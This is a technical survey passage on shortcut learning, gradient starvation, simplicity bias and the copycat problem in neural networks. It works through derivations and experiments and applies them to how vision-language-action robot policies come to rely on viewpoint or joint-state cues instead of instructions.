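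These datasets are artificial, and their features are unusually easy to separate. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found a similar problem in real images. They studied tissue slides, textiles, ground surfaces and other subjects where fine texture identifies the class. Networks trained on these images depended mostly on low-frequency components, the gradual changes of brightness and colour that come from things like shading. Removing some of those components from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on familiar data and by up to 40% on images with added fog.

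So the networks had been using the less informative part of the image even where that lowered their ordinary test score. This fits the linear example, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's energy and so are the large input. The effect depends on the subject of the images. On CIFAR-10, which contains images of everyday objects, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6%. Some pretrained models also relied on low frequencies, although large ones could overcome the problem.

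### Availability and predictivity

A cue can be simple because it is large, because it fills more of the image, or because it takes fewer steps to compute. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) group these properties under availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. They contrast availability with predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right answer.

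They generated data from two hidden features so that they could vary predictivity and availability independently. They controlled predictivity by changing how much the classes overlapped, and availability mainly by multiplying one feature's contribution to the input. They then measured shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relied on the more available feature than the statistically best classifier would. This comparison is important because even a good classifier should make some use of an imperfect cue that adds information.

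When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available feature even when it was less predictive. At 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification, deeper networks had a stronger bias. When the features were the colours of a circle and a square, an image classifier likewise relied on the colour of the bigger shape.

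The background of a photograph usually covers far more pixels than the object. Hermann and colleagues found that bird classifiers identified more birds correctly on conflicting backgrounds when the background took up less of the image or lost its colour. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed the same pattern, so ordinary pretraining did not remove the bias. A robot faces a similar imbalance because moving the camera changes almost every pixel, while the named object may cover only a small patch.

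Availability also depends on the network. A pretrained backbone may turn the words "red cup" and the pixels of the cup into strong, closely related internal features. The layers above it could then receive a larger signal from the intended cue than from the viewpoint, but researchers would have to measure this in any particular VLA.

### Whether the bias outlasts training

Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in fully trained linear models, but a clear bias once they added a single nonlinear hidden layer. The linear result agrees with the worked example, where the model relies on the shortcut at first but later stops. The example therefore explains the order of learning better than it explains the final state of a deep network.

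A calculation based on the tangent kernel supports the experiments. In it, linear networks are exactly unbiased, and networks with rectified linear units, a common nonlinearity, are biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The calculation replaces the kernel with an approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. Even then, the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure used, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

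Lim and colleagues dispute the assumption of tight classes, because real images of one class vary a lot. Without it, even a linear network can keep the bias. Suppose the data fall into clusters whose centres $\mu_k$ lie at right angles to one another. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Leaving out its sign, the weight that a fully trained linear network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ is

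$$w_k=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

Suppose one cluster has 95% of the examples and another has 5%, both with centres at distance 1. If the variance is 0.001, their weights are nearly equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. If the variance is 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33, so the network depends mostly on the direction of the common cluster and does worse on new examples from the rare one.

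These weights minimise the squared error, so a better optimiser would reach the same values. This part of the bias therefore comes from the data and the loss, whereas the temporary preference in the worked example comes from the path that gradient descent takes. The worked example ended with no bias because its intended cue had no noise. If that cue had been noisy, the best linear model would also have used the shortcut.

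Cross-entropy also helps the bias last, because the training signal for other features shrinks once the model gives confident correct answers. This effect is known as gradient starvation.

### Networks with several inputs

A VLA receives camera images, words and joint angles as separate inputs. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks with several inputs come to rely on whichever they can learn from fastest, and then learn little from the rest.

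Their networks had one branch for each input, with connections that passed information between the branches. To measure how much an input contributed, they replaced the information from it with an average and checked how much accuracy the other branch lost. If $A$ is that branch's normal accuracy and $A'$ its accuracy after the replacement, the utilisation rate is

$$\frac{A-A'}{A}.$$

In a network that recognised hand gestures from depth and colour video, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. The colour branch relied heavily on depth information, while the depth branch barely used colour.

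A second experiment used digits in two versions, one coloured and one grey. Colour identified the digit almost perfectly in the training set but was much less reliable in the test set. A network that saw only the grey version reached 99% accuracy, while one that saw both reached 45%. Wu and colleagues then changed the training procedure to speed up learning from whichever input was lagging, and accuracy rose to 91%. This is better evidence than a correlation between learning speed and reliance, because changing the speed also changed the reliance.

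A network can ignore an input without visibly losing accuracy. On the gesture data, and on a set of three-dimensional objects seen from the front and the back, ordinary networks with two inputs were slightly more accurate than the best network with one. Networks also sometimes rely on words and ignore the other input. In visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture, earlier researchers had found networks that ignored the picture and guessed from the wording of the question.

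When inputs are equally easy to learn, chance can decide which one a network relies on more. Wu and colleagues gave networks two copies of the same input and found that the imbalance favored each copy about equally often. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for networks that process each input separately and add the features at the end. In their simplified data, a jointly trained network properly learns only some of the inputs, those that happen to match its random starting weights better.

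Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier on product images and text, then froze the part that processed each input and tested how much it had learned. For some product categories, accuracy from the image part fell to zero, although a network trained on images alone had recognised some of those products. So for these categories, the internal features also lacked the image information needed to recognise the products.

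None of these networks was a robot policy, and most started from random weights. In a model like π0, though, the joint angles go straight into the action expert, while the instruction first passes through a backbone whose output the expert has not yet learned to use. If a network relies on the input it learns to use fastest, this favors the joint angles.

### Why varied tasks can favour the general solution

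Shortcuts are not always learned fastest. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes training as a race between pathways through a network, where each can reduce the same error and the fastest removes most of it. A pathway learns faster when its inputs and outputs are strongly related, as in the earlier theory, and when many tasks use it, because each task contributes to its gradient.

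They studied a network with $M$ groups of inputs and $M$ groups of outputs, where a task consists of passing information from one input group to one output group. The network could give every task its own pathway, or send all $M^2$ tasks through a shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. If $P$ tasks share the hidden layer, its weight $B_2$ grows according to

$$\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,\big(S-B_2B_1^2D\big),$$

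where $B_1$ is the weight in the layers on either side, $S$ is the strength of the input–output relation and $D$ is the variance of the input. With ten groups on each side, full sharing makes the factor in front 100 times larger than it is for separate pathways. The outer layers gain a factor of 10. The shared solution therefore wins the race.

It is also the more general solution, because once every input group feeds into a common representation and every output group can read from it, the network can handle combinations that were not in its training data. But the network did this reliably only when the training set covered about 40% of the combinations. With fewer, the shared pathway did not learn sufficiently faster than the separate ones, and the network made large errors on new combinations. Saxe and colleagues found nearly the same threshold with altered versions of two standard image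 datasets, one with 1,600 combinations and the other with 10,000.

For robots, scenes correspond to the input groups and tasks to the output groups. Ten scenes with a different task in each cover only 10% of the combinations, well below the threshold. Filming several tasks in every scene would make a shared way of finding and grasping objects faster to learn. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a call for more research on how training shapes models, cites parallel experiments in language, where the mix of training sentences determined whether a model learned grammatical rules or surface shortcuts.

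However, the 40% figure is not a target for robot datasets. The network in that experiment received switches that specified which input and output each task used. A VLA has to work that out from the instruction, and a shortcut replaces that step. Generalisation also required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights fitted the training data just as well but never formed the shared representation, and a pretrained backbone starts with weights that are neither small nor random.

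### How much data it takes to drop a shortcut

The worked example shows how long a model needs to train before the correct rule takes over. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how many examples it needs. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost, the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. With $N$ examples, a rule $p$ costs

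$$L(p)+N\,D(p),$$

where $L$ is the description length and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per example. The theory predicts that a network will use the cheapest rule. A complex but accurate rule becomes cheaper than a simple shortcut once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{rule}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{rule}}}.$$

Suppose the intended rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, it needs 0.29 extra bits per example to correct its errors, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is right 98% of the time, this takes about 7,000 examples. If the shortcut is always right, its total description stays shorter no matter how much more of the same data is added.

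For robots, $N$ should probably be the number of independent pairings of scene and instruction, not the number of frames.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable cue. As the training set grew, the networks switched from using colour to using shape. Across a range of set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

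More data could also make shortcut learning worse. In another version, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the answer better than the shape did, but only in the settings where the training images came from. To use it, a network had to memorise many different patterns. Networks relied on the shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermark when they had more, which would make them unreliable in a new setting. A robot dataset could have the same problem if each laboratory's recordings contain small, consistent details that indicate the task. Collecting more recordings in the same laboratories would then strengthen the network's reliance on those details.

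The high correlation is less surprising given how the researchers measured description length. They trained networks on one cue at a time and added up the extra loss before each network had learned its cue, so a "simple" cue is by definition one that the network learns from few examples. The theory can therefore predict, from measurements of each cue alone, which one a network will use when both are present, but it does not explain why colour is easier than shape. So far it covers only cleanly separate cues.

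It also gives a reason to expect pretraining to help. A network that already recognises objects needs fewer additional bits to describe a rule about objects, so it should switch to that rule with less data. If pretraining made the intended rule take fewer additional bits than the shortcut from the start, the network would use the intended rule even where the shortcut is always right. For a VLA, however, the bit count also includes the mapping from the backbone's features to movements, which an action expert with random weights has to learn from the demonstrations.

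## Why can the harder feature then stop being learned?

Gradient descent can learn the easy feature first and still learn the harder one later. In the two-weight model, it relied on the shortcut first and took about 32 times as long to switch to the correct rule. It switched because the shortcut left some error for the harder feature to remove. In gradient starvation, the harder feature receives little further training because the easy feature has removed the error on nearly every example, or because the network has memorised the exceptions. Most of the theory concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so only some of it carries over to the many robot policies trained on squared or absolute error.

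### How confident answers shrink the gradient

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, by the sign of its output $f(x)$. The product $m=y\,f(x)$ is the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. For one example, the cross-entropy and the size of its slope are

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad |\ell'(m)|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

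The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. An example's contribution to every weight update is proportional to this slope, whichever feature produced the margin. If a classifier has to tell task C from task D, and the viewpoint alone already gives every recording a margin of 5, the weights that process the instruction get about 1/75 of the training signal they got at the start, even if they have learned nothing yet.

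Exceptions, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, have the opposite effect. At a margin of −5, the slope is 0.993, about 150 times as large as for an example that the shortcut gets right with a margin of +5. If 2% of the recordings are exceptions like this, they produce about three times as much gradient as the other 98% combined. Starvation is therefore most severe when there are no exceptions, or when the network has already memorised them.

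### A theorem for two features

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal definition. They studied very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of the weights. Let $\Phi_0$ hold the derivative of each training output with respect to each weight, and let $Y$ be a diagonal matrix of the labels. The features come from the decomposition

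$$Y\Phi_0=USV^{\top},\qquad z=U^{\top}Y\hat y.$$

Here $s_j$, an entry of $S$, is the strength of feature $j$, column $j$ of $U$ shows how much of it each example contains, and $z_j$ is how strongly the network's outputs $\hat y$ respond to it. If $z_j^*$ is the response after training, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

Making one feature stronger makes the trained network respond less to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved this for networks trained on two classes and two features of unequal strength, using cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The proof assumes the features are weakly coupled, meaning each example contains mostly one feature and a small amount of the other.

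The term "starvation" is too strong for this result, which shows that the response to the weaker feature falls, but not that it falls to zero. $z^*$ is also the response at the minimum of the loss, so a better optimiser would reach it too. In this simplified network, the starvation therefore comes from the loss and the data, not from the route that gradient descent takes.

They also trained a real network, with 500 hidden units, to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes along the horizontal axis. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

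The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the outputs:

$$L=\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\hat y_i^{\,2}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss on a single example is now lowest at a margin of about 1.6, and beyond that point gradient descent reduces the margin. On the two-dimensional data, the network recovered its curved boundary.

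Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the penalty on the task of telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. With the penalty, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The researchers tuned four settings for this version of the penalty.

A test with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. However, the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Even the best classifier for the training data would use the colour when the two disagreed. The ordinary network's failure therefore doesn't show that cross-entropy starved a better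 feature. The penalised network had still learned the colour, but it was less confident about it, so the shape could determine its prediction.

### Networks that learn their own features

In a very wide network that stays nearly linear, the features are fixed from the start. By contrast, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that has to build the intended feature during training. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule known as XOR, and neither alone predicts the label. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of examples. Each training step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise exceptions.

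The shortcut weights grow exponentially at first. After that, the upper limit on how fast the XOR weights can grow contains a factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin the shortcut provides. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network ends up classifying nearly all ordinary examples correctly but nearly all exceptions incorrectly, even after about as much training as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as the number of inputs grows.

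For a fixed share of exceptions they offer a simplified calculation with one neuron. The shortcut's margin settles where the exceptions and the ordinary examples pull equally hard, and the XOR weight then grows at a rate $R$:

$$\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},\qquad R=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*.$$

With a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting weight of 0.01, the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after about 250 steps if 10% of examples are exceptions. It takes about 690 steps with 2% and 8,100 with 0.1%. A full network probably takes longer, since XOR was still strongly suppressed in a simulated one with 10% exceptions. With more exceptions, some neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The shortcut never disappeared, and the network ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two features.

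Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, reached a starker conclusion for infinitely wide networks trained with cross-entropy. If only one input can separate the classes with a single cut-off, the trained network depends on that input alone. This is true no matter how many other inputs could separate the classes with a more complicated boundary, provided that the inputs are independent within each class and training converges. They study such shallow networks partly because engineers often put one on top of a large pretrained model. Fine-tuning might therefore not use all of the pretrained features, rich as they may be.

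In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) found that on XOR-like data the bias towards simple features grows stronger late in cross-entropy training, as the loss approaches zero. This part of their analysis assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way, which they checked by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions, and their tests on images of digits paired with photographs support this.

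### A shortcut that adds no information

In many shortcut problems, the shortcut helps predict the training labels. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature is always right and the shortcut adds no further information about the label. It argues that cross-entropy favours whichever solution gets large margins with small weights.

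They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the label itself, another was the shortcut, which was ten times as large and matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the rest were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly and its loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut matched the label, and about 30% when the shortcut didn't.

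As the loss of a linear classifier approaches zero, the direction of its weights approaches the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Using only the intended input takes a weight of 1, so $\|w\|^2=1$. A shortcut that is $B$ times as large needs a weight of only $1/B$, but it leaves $k$ exceptions that the model must memorise from their noise. With $d$ noise inputs, and assuming that the noise in different examples points in unrelated directions, the total comes to about

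$$\frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}.$$

For $B=10$, $d=300$ and ten exceptions, this is 0.14, far below 1. Puli and colleagues formalized this comparison, proving that if the shortcut is large enough and the exceptions are few enough relative to the number of inputs, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the intended input. The result does not require the model to have more weights than examples.

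The paper's experiment had about 100 exceptions, for which the rough total is 1.34, more than the total for the intended rule. The theorem also requires the number of inputs to exceed $k\log(3n)$ times an unspecified constant, where $n$ is the number of examples, and $k\log(3n)$ alone is about 800 here. The theorem therefore explains the mechanism but probably does not cover the experiment.

The type of network also affects which solution gradient descent tends to find. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), fully connected linear networks tend towards the same maximum-margin solution, while networks in which each input has its own chain of weights tend towards solutions that use few inputs.

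### Losses that keep margins equal

In this experiment, a model that uses only the intended input gives every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions, unless memorised noise exactly cancels the difference. Puli and colleagues proved that noise can't cancel it exactly when there are more examples than inputs, so a linear model with equal margins must then rely on the intended input alone.

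They therefore designed losses that rise again once the margin passes some target. One of them multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, before applying cross-entropy:

$$\ell(m)=\log\left(1+e^{-m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The constant $T$ sets where the loss is lowest. Spectral decoupling belongs to the same family, and all four of the tested losses solved the linear problem.

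| Worst-group accuracy | Cross-entropy | Four margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Water birds and land birds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Toxic online comments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Each method was run only twice, but every loss improved performance on every dataset. Changing the learning rate and weight decay under plain cross-entropy also moved worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs by more than 20 points, possibly because large values of these settings stop the margins from growing.

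Puli and colleagues doubt that gradient starvation explains these results, because spectral decoupling works on their linear data even though the data violate an assumption of Pezeshki and colleagues' theory. Lim and colleagues question the maximum-margin explanation. They proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, a linear network's relative weights approach those given by squared error, which still favour the larger clusters when examples within a cluster vary. In a small two-dimensional test, adding the penalty to squared error did not move a nonlinear network's decision boundary. These findings are compatible with Puli and colleagues' results, because the intended input in Puli and colleagues' data has no noise, so a model can use it to give every example exactly the same margin.

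### Two redundant cues under a regression loss

With labels of $\pm1$, squared error is lowest when every margin equals 1, so it does not reward margins larger than that. This does not protect robot policies from shortcut learning if the cues are perfectly redundant.

Let the target be $y=\pm1$. One cue is $By$ and the other, the intended one, is $y$, so both are always right. The output is $w_1By+w_2y$ and both weights start at zero. Every example then has the same remaining error, $r=1-Bw_1-w_2$ when measured in the direction of $y$, and gradient descent on half the squared error gives

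$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=B\,r,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=r.$$

The weight $w_1$ is therefore always $B$ times $w_2$, and the larger cue's share of the output is

$$\frac{Bw_1}{Bw_1+w_2}=\frac{B^2}{B^2+1}.$$

The error shrinks as $e^{-(B^2+1)t}$, and training stops when it is gone. For $B=3$, the larger cue then supplies 90% of the output and the intended cue 10%. In a crossed test with $y=+1$ and the larger cue reversed, the output is $-0.9+0.1=-0.8$, so the model follows the wrong cue. On its own, the intended cue would have supplied the whole output. With both cues present, its final contribution is $1/(B^2+1)$, which falls as $B^2$ rises, as the definition of gradient starvation describes.

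Other losses divide the output in the same ratio because they scale both updates equally. Cross-entropy multiplies both by the slope $1/(1+e^m)$, and absolute error (L1) multiplies both by a constant until the error reaches zero. Under cross-entropy the weights keep growing, but the larger cue always supplies 90% of the output.

Changing the optimiser changes the ratio. If both weights move in equal steps, as they roughly do at first under the common optimiser Adam, the larger cue's share is $B/(B+1)$, or 75% for $B=3$. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines spectral gradient descent, which equalises the strength of the directions in a matrix update. In two-layer linear networks trained on squared error, this method does not learn the strongest patterns first, so it lacks the simplicity bias of ordinary gradient descent.

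### When exceptions correct the model

If the shortcut is sometimes wrong, the result depends on whether the model can memorise the exceptions. The two-weight model cannot, and training with squared error eventually removes all its reliance on the shortcut. Cross-entropy does the same in this model, because any weight on the shortcut lowers the margin on the exceptions.

When some inputs are noise, the choice of loss can determine whether a linear model relies on the shortcut. Suppose there are more training examples than input dimensions and the intended cue is always right. The model can then reach zero squared error only by giving every example a margin of 1, which, by Puli and colleagues' result on equal margins, means using the intended cue alone. If it is trained with cross-entropy on the same data, it can end up relying on the shortcut.

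This advantage of squared error disappears when there are many more inputs than examples. Take 500 examples with ten exceptions, a shortcut with $B=3$, and 10,000 noise inputs that point in unrelated directions. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at the smallest weights that fit every example exactly. If $p$ is the contribution of the intended cue and $q$ that of the shortcut, these weights minimise

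$$p^2+\frac{q^2}{9}+\frac{490}{10{,}000}(1-p-q)^2+\frac{10}{10{,}000}(1-p+q)^2.$$

The last two terms are the penalty for memorising whatever the cues leave unexplained. The solution is $p\approx0.03$ and $q\approx0.29$. The memorised noise supplies the rest during training but doesn't help with new examples, and the model gets about 95% of new conflicting cases wrong. Further training doesn't change this, because the training error is already zero. A VLA with billions of weights and 500 demonstrations could be in a similar position.

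| Conclusion | Loss | Conditions of the proof or derivation |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger easy feature reduces the response to a coupled one | Cross-entropy | Very wide network, two classes, two features (Pezeshki and colleagues) |
| A shortcut can outweigh an intended cue that is always right | Cross-entropy | Linear model, few exceptions, many noise inputs (Puli and colleagues) |
| A shortcut suppresses an XOR feature | Cross-entropy | Two-layer network, very rare exceptions (LaBonte and Muthukumar) |
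| Redundant cues share the output in the ratio $B^2:1$ | Cross-entropy, squared or absolute error | Linear model, zero starting weights, plain gradient descent |
| An imperfect shortcut loses all its weight | Squared error | Linear model, noiseless intended cue, more examples than inputs |
| An imperfect shortcut keeps most of its weight | Squared error | Linear model, many more noise inputs than examples |

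The theorems about cross-entropy apply most closely to policies such as OpenVLA, which predict action tokens, though the theorems cover two classes rather than OpenVLA's 256 bins. Human demonstrations also vary, so a policy may be unable to give one bin a very high probability without memorising the recording. In that case, the loss saturates less than it does in a clean classification problem.

### Flow matching

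Flow matching is closer to squared error. π0.5, the successor to π0, trains on the same kind of flow-matching loss, as *See Less, Specify More* (2026) sets out. Each direction that the network predicts implies a guess $\hat A$ at the recorded chunk $A$. If $\tau$ is again the recorded chunk's share of the noisy mixture, substituting the guess into the loss gives

$$L_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\hat A-A\|^2}{(1-\tau)^2}\right].$$

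At each noise level, the action loss is a squared error on the action multiplied by a constant. The weights that process the instruction receive a consistent training signal only if the remaining error correlates with the instruction. Once the model can predict from the viewpoint everything about the action that the instruction could explain, that correlation is gone, and those weights receive only noise. This argument doesn't show how much a large network will rely on each cue before that point.

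Recent papers use the term "gradient starvation" for other effects under squared losses. *OMP* (2025), which proposes a robot policy that generates actions in one step, applies it to small movements. If the predicted and target velocities have lengths $\rho$ and $\rho^*$ and differ by an angle $\alpha$, the squared error and its slope with respect to the angle are

$$\rho^2+\rho^{*2}-2\rho\rho^*\cos\alpha,\qquad 2\rho\rho^*\sin\alpha.$$

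When both lengths shrink to a tenth, the signal for correcting the direction shrinks to a hundredth. This could harm slow, precise adjustments, but a competing cue doesn't cause it. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term to mean that high-curvature directions dominate the gradient in a quadratic approximation to the loss. In that approximation, the gradient along each direction depends only on the error remaining in that direction, so the paper describes a difference in learning speed.

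The most relevant experiment on robot policies is by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*. They prove that once an arm's movement reveals the task, a policy can ignore the instruction for the rest of the recording without increasing its cross-entropy or flow-matching loss.

Changing the instruction partway through an episode tests whether trained policies will follow a new one. In one pair of simulated tasks, the robot had to fetch one of two identical bowls. π0 and π0.5 followed the new instruction in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only two of 80 when it came 15 steps later, well before the gripper reached the bowl. In most of the trials where π0.5 received the new instruction late, the arm completed the old task.

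A comparison on LIBERO Goal suggests that redundancy is a more likely cause than the passage of time. When the new instruction named a different object, π0.5 followed it in 12 of 48 trials after 20 steps and in 7 of 48 after 40. When only the object's destination changed, π0.5 followed the new instruction in all 48 trials up to step 40. During those steps, the arm's motion showed which object it was heading for but not where it would take the object.

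These policies had learned to use the instruction at the start of an episode, so any starvation was confined to situations where another cue was enough. In one trial, attention to the instruction in the part of π0.5 that produces actions was still 92% of its level at the start, but the action moved only 13% of the way towards what the new instruction required. Li and colleagues' proof explains why the loss does not penalise this failure. They attribute the failure to simplicity bias, but their experiment does not track how the training signal changed.

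A direct test would be to train the same policy with different losses on the same recordings, vary the strength of the redundant cue, and run crossed tests at intervals. *FineVLA* (2026) has most of what this requires, with an L1 policy and a flow-matching policy built on the same 4-billion-parameter backbone, but its experiments vary the instructions and keep each policy's loss fixed. Loss curves alone would not be enough, because flow-matching loss values are not comparable with direct action error, as *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) explains.

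## Why does scoring one action at a time reward copying and momentary cues?

Robots move smoothly, so the next action usually resembles the last one. A policy that just continues the current movement can therefore have a very low action loss without being able to decide where the arm should go. Even if the demonstrations show clearly how to decide, the decisions take up only a few moments of each demonstration, and a loss that scores every moment separately gives those moments little weight.

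### How far copying gets

Suppose one joint follows a sine wave sampled 100 times per cycle, so that $a_t=\sin(\delta t)$ with $\delta=2\pi/100$. A policy that repeats the previous action makes the error

$$a_t-a_{t-1}=2\sin\frac{\delta}{2}\,\cos\left(\delta t-\frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

The mean square of this error is $2\sin^2(\delta/2)$, while the variance of the movement is 1/2. Copying therefore leaves this share of the variance unexplained:

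$$4\sin^2\frac{\delta}{2}\approx\delta^2\approx 0.0039.$$

A policy that copies the previous action explains 99.6% of the variance in the actions, yet it uses no information about the task. Sampling twice as often cuts the unexplained share to a quarter, so copying scores better on a faster controller even though the task is the same. A policy that extends a straight line through the last two actions leaves only 0.0016% unexplained.

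### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, called this the copycat problem. Their example is a car at a red light. The human driver brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then accelerates. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong at only one step of the recording, when the light turns green, because at the next step it can copy the driver's acceleration. When the policy drives, it copies its own previous action, so it keeps braking and the car never leaves the light.

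Wen and colleagues proposed that copying arises when successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out the last action from its input. A policy that receives two consecutive images can do this by comparing them. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), networks commonly learn to recover past actions from a series of images even when those actions are not in the input. Earlier researchers had described this copying failure as "inertia" or "causal confusion".

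Wen and colleagues looked for copying by cloning experts in six simulated control tasks and training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in all six tasks. The squared error was about a fortieth of the error on the expert's actions for a humanoid, and about a third for a running robot called Half-Cheetah. Smoothing could explain some of this difference, since a network that averages over its training examples will tend to move more regularly than the expert. But the policies whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's also tended to earn the least reward, and some of the Half-Cheetah robots never started to move.

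Validating on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert's last action predicts the next one very well there too. Wen and colleagues point out that giving a policy a longer history can improve its predictions on held-out demonstrations while making it worse at the task. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) stress in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that this is not overfitting, because the training and validation losses are both low.

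Their remedy trains the part of the network that processes the history to predict the change in action, $a_t-a_{t-1}$. Repeating the last action amounts to always predicting zero change, which explains none of the variation in this target. The method beat earlier ones in a driving simulator and on simulated robots. When actions follow a sine wave, however, the last change predicts the next change as well as the last action predicts the next action, so the remedy relies on the important changes being abrupt, like braking for a pedestrian.

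Some newer policies have the opposite fault. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that received the last 16 time steps on three simulated tasks. It measured the error in predicting each action from the previous one, then divided the error for the expert's actions by the error for the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's, which suggests copying. Policies trained by regression scored above 1. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise, scored far below 1, meaning their actions were much less predictable than the expert's. The randomness in how a diffusion policy samples its actions may account for part of that.

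Torne and colleagues then trained the diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, and success improved. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports mixed results with a similar method and found that some of the benefit came from freezing the image encoder. So relying heavily on past actions is not always a fault, and the right amount depends on the task.

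### Low validation loss and a robot that barely moves

Most VLAs receive only the current observation, so they can't infer the previous action by comparing successive images. But they can infer it from the joint angles if an action is a target position for each joint, because the arm's current position is then close to the previous target. When a joint's angle follows a sine wave, a single value fits both the upward and the downward swing, but the angles of several joints together usually identify the point in the movement.

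An engineering student describes the result in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an account of six weeks spent training a VLA to do household tasks. The robot mostly jittered in place, however low the validation loss fell. The student concluded that the policy had learned to continue whatever motion the joint state implied, but not to start one. In response, the team hid the joint state in 60% of training examples at first and less often later. The post doesn't compare otherwise identical policies with and without this change, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for the cause.

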